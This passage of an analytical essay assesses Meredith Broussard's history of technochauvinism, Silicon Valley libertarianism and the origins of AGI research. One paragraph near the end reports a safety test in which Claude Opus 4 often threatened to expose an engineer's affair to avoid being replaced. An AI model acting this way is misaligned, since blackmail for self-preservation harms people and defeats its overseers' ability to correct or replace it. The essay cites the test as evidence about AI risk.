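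American law explains more of the freedom that websites later enjoyed. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the indecency rule in a case whose plaintiffs included Barlow's own foundation. Another section of the same act, Section 230, survived and protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. The Clinton administration also announced in 1997 that private companies should lead the development of online commerce. Barlow's friends argued for that kind of policy, and Turner describes Congress welcoming them. Broussard's argument would be stronger if she said that they helped persuade officials to leave the internet alone, rather than that they made it borderless.

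Those officials had other reasons to listen. Turner (2019), in *Machine Politics*, recalls Ronald Reagan telling an audience in London in 1989 that "the David of the microchip" would bring down totalitarianism. Reagan had made his name in California partly by attacking the Berkeley protesters. He and Barlow both expected computers to set people free, which suggests the idea had at least one source outside the counterculture, in Cold War conservatism.

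### Thiel's escape from politics

Peter Thiel co-founded the payments company PayPal and was the first outside investor in Facebook. In *The Education of a Libertarian* (Cato Unbound, 2009), he describes how he lost faith in politics. He had started a student newspaper at Stanford in the late 1980s to fight the campus orthodoxy, but concluded that he had mostly reached people who already agreed with him. After the bank rescues of 2008, he thought the cause was hopeless. He wrote, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible," and proposed that libertarians use technology to escape politics.

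Thiel listed three places to go: cyberspace, the ocean and outer space. He explained that PayPal's founders had wanted to create a world currency free of government control. He was also helping to fund seasteading, the founding of settlements on the ocean. He thought outer space was too far off to help before the second half of the century. He also wrote that the growth of welfare and the extension of the vote to women had made "capitalist democracy" an oxymoron. He later added that he did not want to disenfranchise anyone, though he had little hope that voting would improve matters.

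The New Communalists had also decided that politics was futile and that small groups with the right tools should build a new society somewhere else. The Patheos article *The internet's utopian libertarianism* quotes a writer who hears Barlow's language in both Thiel's essay and a book by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

Thiel, however, traces his libertarianism to "the faith of my teenage years" and mentions campus battles, finance and Robert Heinlein's science fiction, but not Brand, Barlow or the communes. Broussard's word "derives" is therefore too strong in his case. She might reply that Brand's circle had already made libertarian talk respectable in Silicon Valley when Thiel arrived, which is plausible but a much weaker claim.

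Thiel is also an imperfect example of technochauvinism, because he had more doubts than Barlow about whether technology would bring freedom. In the same essay, he warned against "technological utopianism", by which he meant the idea that technology will guarantee freedom by its own momentum, and admitted that an escape into cyberspace might be "more imaginary than real".

### Other histories, other protagonists

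Barbrook and Cameron wrote about the combination of hippie culture and free-market beliefs more than twenty years before Broussard, and they were just as hostile to it. They described a faith that mixed San Francisco's bohemian culture with the entrepreneurial zeal of the high-tech industries, and whose believers expected the internet to make everyone "both hip and rich". Their main objection was that these believers had forgotten that public money built the computer industry and the internet, and that unpaid amateurs contributed much of the rest. They also pointed out that the digital frontier left out poor Californians, many of them Black, who lived alongside it.

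Their essay treats the mixture as a contradiction that only optimism held together. Turner thinks instead that the communards and the Republicans of the 1990s already had a good deal in common, including a fondness for elites with technical skills and a dislike of traditional government. He therefore rejects the familiar story that capitalism captured an innocent youth movement. In his view, *Wired* didn't betray the 1960s when it put Newt Gingrich, the Republican leader in Congress, on its cover. USC's *Cybernetic Utopias* (2025), a university text, also dates the emergence of a distinct "cyberlibertarianism" to the 1990s. Turner's account seems stronger to me because it explains why so few of the people involved noticed a contradiction.

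Turner and the two Westminster critics study what people said about computers. Broussard mostly adds the consequences, having counted missing textbooks and ridden in a self-driving car. She also brings in AI, which is marginal to their accounts. In her interview with The Verge (2018), she gave Twitter as an example of technochauvinism because its managers believed that a computer could "administer society" and preferred algorithms to paying people to moderate the conversation. Her example connects the old hope of a community without government to a decision about staffing.

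Joy Lisi Rankin's *A People's History of Computing in the United States* (2018) includes almost none of these people. The Nation's review of the book, *Computers Were Supposed to Be Good*, starts in 1964 at Dartmouth College, where John Kemeny and Thomas Kurtz built a network that let up to 20 terminals share one computer. Kurtz wanted access to be free to every student, as in a public library, and 80 percent of students and 40 percent of the faculty came to use the network. At the University of Illinois, people came to use a teaching system called PLATO to send messages, play games and organize politically. Minnesota connected its schools to a shared network, on which pupils played *The Oregon Trail*.

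These users had online communities through public institutions well before the WELL. Rankin's history is therefore evidence against the idea that loving computers naturally leads people to dislike government. It also shows how public computing lost ground. Minnesota's school computing consortium signed a contract with Apple in 1978, and the state later sold the consortium to investors.

Rankin's evidence makes it harder to blame sexism in computing on Minsky's circle. Dartmouth admitted no women as students until 1972, and its newsletter called a programming expert with a doctorate "Mrs. Price" while giving her male colleagues their academic titles. Men on PLATO harassed women with obscene messages and threats. The small group Broussard describes was one of several places where computing became hostile to women, and the others had no MIT hackers or communes to influence them.

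### How libertarian is Silicon Valley?

The label "technolibertarian" is older than Broussard's book. The journalist Paulina Borsook used it in *Cyberselfish* (2000), in a passage reproduced by Mars Hill Audio, for attitudes ranging from a taste for small government to "anarcho-capitalism, and beyond". Borsook added that for some people it was only "reflexive guild membership", or thinking what their coworkers thought.

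David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra tested the libertarian label in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2019). They surveyed more than 600 founders and executives of American technology companies about taxes, social programs, trade and regulation, and compared their answers with those of political donors and the general public. The entrepreneurs were mostly Democrats and supported redistribution, including higher taxes on the rich and universal health care. They were much more conservative on regulation, and tended to want weaker unions and to think government should make it easier to fire workers. Only about a quarter favored a state that provides defense and police and otherwise leaves people alone to earn what they can.

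The entrepreneurs thus shared the technolibertarian dislike of regulation, but most did not share the wider wish to free individuals from government. The researchers also questioned Stanford undergraduates and found similar leanings among those studying computer science. This suggests that people bring some of these views to the industry, though it doesn't explain where the students got them.

Thiel is thus unusual, though perhaps less so than the survey implies. An article in Wired argued that he differs from other technology leaders mainly in acting openly on ideas that they are more cautious about. He also has long-standing business ties to the state through Palantir, which he co-founded. The company received early money from the CIA's investment fund and sells software to armies and police forces. Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy* calls him and the investor Marc Andreessen hypocritical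 for "self-proclaimed free-marketeers" because they are close to Donald Trump.

The survey came before several technology leaders moved toward Trump. Elon Musk spent the first months of 2025 cutting federal agencies for Trump while his rocket company held large federal contracts. That August, Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund of more than $100 million to oppose candidates who wanted strict AI laws. Their backing shows the same resistance to regulation that the survey found.

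Other leaders have asked for regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a law for the most advanced AI developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. It also reported that David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors.

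Sacks may be right about Amodei's motive, but Amodei isn't a libertarian in either case. Whether he sincerely wants the state to be able to stop his own company's work or wants it to stop his rivals, he has departed from Barlow's position. Broussard's description fits Sacks and Andreessen in 2026 much better than it fits the heads of the leading AI companies.

Altschuler complains that Broussard goes "over the top". He cites her statements that technochauvinists adopt the ideology of "anarcho-capitalists" and help to distribute drugs, and her closing list of the harms of digital technology, which runs from identity theft to the election of Trump. The best reply is that her harshest political language describes real and powerful people. Thiel published his doubts about democracy, and Borsook had found anarcho-capitalists in the industry in 2000. But this reply works only for named individuals,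 because most of the entrepreneurs in the survey wanted universal health care, and an anarcho-capitalist would abolish the government that pays for it. Broussard is also less hostile to computers than Altschuler suggests, since she told The Verge that "technology is terrific".

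## Does this history explain today's pursuit of AGI?

Broussard wrote *Artificial Unintelligence* in 2017, when few people outside the field had heard of OpenAI. In passages that her thesis reprints, she calls general AI "the Hollywood version" of the technology. She writes that computer scientists enjoy discussing it because most of them know science fiction well. If she was right that they gave up on general AI in the 1990s, the companies now trying to build AGI have gone back to an idea their field had abandoned.

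ChatGPT's release in November 2022 did not change Broussard's view much. In MIT Technology Review's *Meet the AI expert who says we should stop using AI so much* (2023), she objected to the idea that AI will one day "reach its full potential" and that everyone should want this. She said computers are good at mathematical problems and bad at social ones, so using AI for everything was "not a future that I cosign on". A month later, in Undark's *Why AI Needs to Be Calibrated for Bias* (2023), she complained that people dramatize the future of AI when they should be discussing the AI that exists.

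Broussard had recently run her own mammograms through an open-source AI program, after treatment for breast cancer, to see whether it would find the disease. The program closely fits her definition of narrow AI. She told Vo (2023), in *An AI Diagnosed Her with Breast Cancer*, that it worked, but that it only drew a circle around an "area of concern" and gave a score between zero and one. She realized that she had expected something more like a doctor's diagnosis, based on her whole medical record.

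Vo also asked about a one-sentence statement in which about 350 technology leaders warned that AI might cause human extinction. Broussard answered that people should talk about the harms AI causes every day. She called large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, an "impressive scientific achievement" that was fun "for the first 20 minutes". She was willing to believe they were useful for something but did not yet know what.

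Broussard writes more bluntly in her thesis that AI is "not an existential threat, merely another technology", and that LLMs "produce mediocrity, not excellence". According to Skidmore College's *'It's not magic'*, she told an audience there in February 2026 that the story of AI taking over the world "distracts from the real harm".

Broussard does not mention AGI by name in any of these statements. She probably considers the companies pursuing it technochauvinist, since she told Vo that she hears technochauvinism in the claim that new AI will transform everything. But someone can try to build AGI without assuming that a computer is the best solution to every problem.

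### What did researchers give up?

Her account of the 1990s describes the mainstream of the field fairly well. Funders had lost patience with AI more than once by then. Bender (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence* that during such periods researchers kept working on practical problems like image processing, often without calling their work AI. A minority still pursued the larger goal. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, for example, began in 1984, and work continued throughout the 1990s on writing common sense into a computer as explicit rules.

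However, GOFAI is the wrong name for the abandoned goal, since people used the symbolic method for modest purposes as well as grand ones. Broussard's own textbook software was a variation on an expert system, so it belongs to the GOFAI tradition, yet it did one narrow job. The physicist Mark Gubrud coined the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, and AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes it as a counterpoint to rule-based expert systems. AGI therefore got its name partly by contrast with GOFAI, which is nearly the opposite of what Broussard wrote.

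Two companies were already pursuing AGI when her book came out. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to "solve intelligence", and Google bought it four years later. OpenAI followed in 2015. Its 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ..." (quoted in Hendrix, 2025, *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*).

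DeepMind also built AlphaGo, Broussard's main example of narrow AI. Its makers saw Go as practice for more general systems. In October 2017 they announced a version that learned without any human games, and in December another that taught itself Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. A program that plays three board games is still narrow, but by the time Broussard's book appeared, DeepMind's best system no longer fit her description of AlphaGo as a machine that drew on human games and could play only Go.

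### What passed down from Minsky's laboratory?

Today's leading models are neural networks, which Minsky famously criticized. He started out as an enthusiast. In 1951 he and a fellow student, Dean Edmonds, built a vacuum-tube machine that imitated about 40 connected neurons, and the Dartmouth proposal he signed listed neural networks among its topics. But in *Perceptrons* (1969) he and Papert proved that the simplest kind of network had severe limits.

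A perceptron, a type of network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had made famous, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and fires if the total is above a threshold. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should fire only when exactly one of them is 1. It must not fire when both are 0, so the threshold cannot be negative. Each weight alone must be above the threshold, so their sum must be too. The perceptron will therefore also fire when both inputs are 1, and no choice of weights can prevent this. Minsky and Papert proved related results for harder problems, such as deciding whether a figure is in one piece.

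A layer of extra units between the inputs and the output solves the two-input problem. Minsky and Papert knew that layered networks could do more, but their intuition that studying them would prove "sterile" was wrong. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized a good way to train such networks. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students in Toronto showed how much layered networks could learn from a huge collection of labeled photographs, a result that Bender says set off the race to build ever-larger models. Historians disagree about how far *Perceptrons* itself held the field back, but the method behind today's AI came from people who worked on layered networks against Minsky's advice.

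Minsky's links to the pursuit of AGI are more direct than any that run through the communes. His former student Ray Kurzweil predicted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that computers would match human intelligence by 2029, and Legg has said that this book helped convince him, years before he co-founded DeepMind. Minsky also supervised the doctorate of Eric Drexler, who co-founded the Foresight Institute to promote nanotechnology, and Gubrud presented the paper that introduced the phrase "artificial general intelligence" at one of the institute's conferences. Minsky was not the only source of the ambition, though. Alan Turing, who owed nothing to MIT, said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably outstrip people and eventually take control.

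Science fiction influenced the field, as Broussard says, but researchers also helped shape Hollywood's idea of general AI. Fictional thinking machines go back at least to Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, from which the word "robot" comes, and by the 1960s researchers were helping to invent them. Kubrick consulted both Minsky and the statistician I. J. Good for *2001*. Good had argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion".

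Bender adds that technologists take advantage of what audiences already know from such stories. When OpenAI launched a more lifelike voice for ChatGPT in May 2024, for example, Sam Altman posted one word, "her", the title of a 2013 film about a man who falls in love with his computer's operating system.

The funding of AI has changed more than the ambition behind it. ARPA gave the early laboratories public money with few conditions. Hinton moved to Canada in 1987 partly because he disliked American military funding of AI, and private investors now pay for most work on AGI. One investor who appears in Broussard's chapter, Peter Thiel, put money into DeepMind early on and was one of the backers OpenAI named when it launched. His support shows that he was interested in AGI, but not that he got this interest from anyone in the 1960s.

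### Breadth, sentience and takeover

Broussard conflates several ideas in her description of general AI. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, finds that definitions of AGI also vary, from human-level intelligence to a new form of life. It helps to separate three questions: how many kinds of work a machine can do, whether it feels anything, and whether it could take power from people.

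On the first question, "narrow" no longer fits the leading models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes giving a single model exams written for people, without training it specifically for them. GPT-4 got the top grade in Advanced Placement biology, art history and statistics, exams that American high school students take for college credit, though it did badly in English literature. Bender's claim that the systems sold as AI are separate and "all purpose-built" is true of the program that read Broussard's mammograms, but not of GPT-4.

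Models can also complete much longer tasks than before. The evaluator METR measures task length by how long a skilled human takes, and a model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes 50% of the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR found that the best model then had a time horizon of about an hour, and that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. But most of the tasks involve software, so the results are better evidence of skill at software work than of broad ability.

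In 2024 Broussard tried NotebookLM, and its summary of her introduction left out her plan for the book. She then wrote of "mediocrity, not excellence", but that phrase is no longer true of LLMs in general. In July 2025 experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored high enough for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school mathematicians, by solving five of the six problems.

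The best models are now too broad to fit Broussard's category of narrow AI. But their results on exams and contests cannot show that the models meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, which covers most paid work.

None of this settles whether a model is sentient. A system might produce everything these tests score without feeling anything, and a mouse, which would fail all of METR's tasks, can probably feel pain.

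Talking to a model does not settle the matter either. Bender retells the story of ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described in 1966. In its best-known version it played a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Today's models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing about feelings, so when one says it is sad, that is little evidence that it is.

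Broussard writes that the computer "has no sentience, and it has no soul". Her usual point, that AI is just math, does not prove this, since scientists can also describe much of what a brain does mathematically. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, compared AI systems with what several scientific theories say consciousness requires. It found no strong candidate for consciousness among existing systems, but also no obvious technical barrier to building one. It assumed that the right kind of computation would be enough for consciousness, which many philosophers deny.

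A machine could take power without being sentient. It would need to make plans, act on them and avoid being stopped. Broussard's book reassures readers with the example of software that recommends songs, which she calls "procedural and unthreatening". She is right about that software, but newer systems can act on their own. In a test described in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), the model played an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails implying that another system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead, though Anthropic had deliberately left it few other options. This is far from taking over a government, but it is not usual behavior for "merely another technology".

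Broussard also claims that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms, which could be true even if the risk is real. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. Broussard could still be right about newspapers and legislatures, which can deal with only a limited number of subjects at once.

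### Other histories of AGI

The best-known rival to Broussard's history is *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Some followers of these movements hope to overcome the limits of human biology, while others want to do the most good over the very long run. Gebru and Torres argue that the seven movements share people and ideas, and trace the movements to twentieth-century eugenics, which ranked people by supposed inborn intelligence.

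This history explains the founding of DeepMind better than Broussard's does. Hassabis and Legg reached Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference Thiel and Kurzweil had helped start. Minsky is also part of this history, since he was on the Extropy Institute's council of advisors. But the seven movements include people who want AGI as soon as possible and others who want to stop anyone from building it, so belonging to one of them cannot by itself explain why someone works on AGI. The movements' eugenic ancestry also doesn't show that engineers at these companies now rank people by their genes.

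Two other writers concentrate on futurists. Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) associates the dream of escaping the body through technology with Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Adam Becker, a science writer trained in astrophysics, argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that technology billionaires' hopes for superintelligence, immortality and space colonies have little scientific support. He also criticizes the billionaires for treating social problems as technical ones, which is close to what Broussard means by technochauvinism.

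Money matters more in the other accounts. AI Now Institute argues that companies have made AGI's supposedly transformative effects central to their pitch to investors. Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) quotes Bender as saying that what companies mean by AI is "venture capitalists, please give us money". The prospect of investment can explain a lot of what has happened since ChatGPT, but it explains less about 2010, when AGI was unfashionable and DeepMind's founders struggled to find funding. Mind Matters quotes the journalist Will Douglas Heaven, who says he has watched the idea of AGI "bubble up from the backwaters" over more than a decade of reporting.

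These critics give too little weight to the fact that the technology started to work. Neural networks improved greatly after 2012 and kept improving as companies made them larger. This attracted engineers and investors who had never cared about Kurzweil or the Extropy Institute. Broussard's history helps explain why a few people wanted AGI when there was little reason to expect it soon, but not why so many others joined them later.

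### Does it matter where the idea came from?

Even if Broussard were right about every link in her history, AGI might still be possible and worth building. Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé correctly proposed that benzene has a ring structure, and he said the idea came to him after he dreamed of a snake biting its own tail.

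A belief's origin counts against it when people have no better reason to hold it. In 1967, Minsky had little evidence for his forecast that researchers would create artificial intelligence within a generation, so a skeptic could reasonably have discounted it after learning how much it owed to his laboratory's optimism. Forecasters can now use results like METR's, which do not depend on why anyone first wanted AGI.

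Those results cannot show that AGI is worth wanting. Broussard's history is more useful on that question, because the people who set a goal decide which problems count, and people with similar lives may overlook the same ones. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI by "economically valuable work", which seems to leave out unpaid work such as a woman looking after her father. In *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) argue that the field should adopt more specific goals, partly because the pursuit of AGI has excluded so many people from deciding what AI should be for.

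Broussard usually uses existing systems to show who gets left out. She told Vo that all an algorithm Rotterdam used to look for welfare fraud did was identify recent immigrants, which is too strong. Lighthouse Reports and *Wired* found that the system ranked welfare recipients for investigation and tended to give higher scores to women, parents and people who spoke little Dutch. It was still unfair to many of them. The reporters discovered this by obtaining the model and its training data, which didn't require any knowledge of Minsky.
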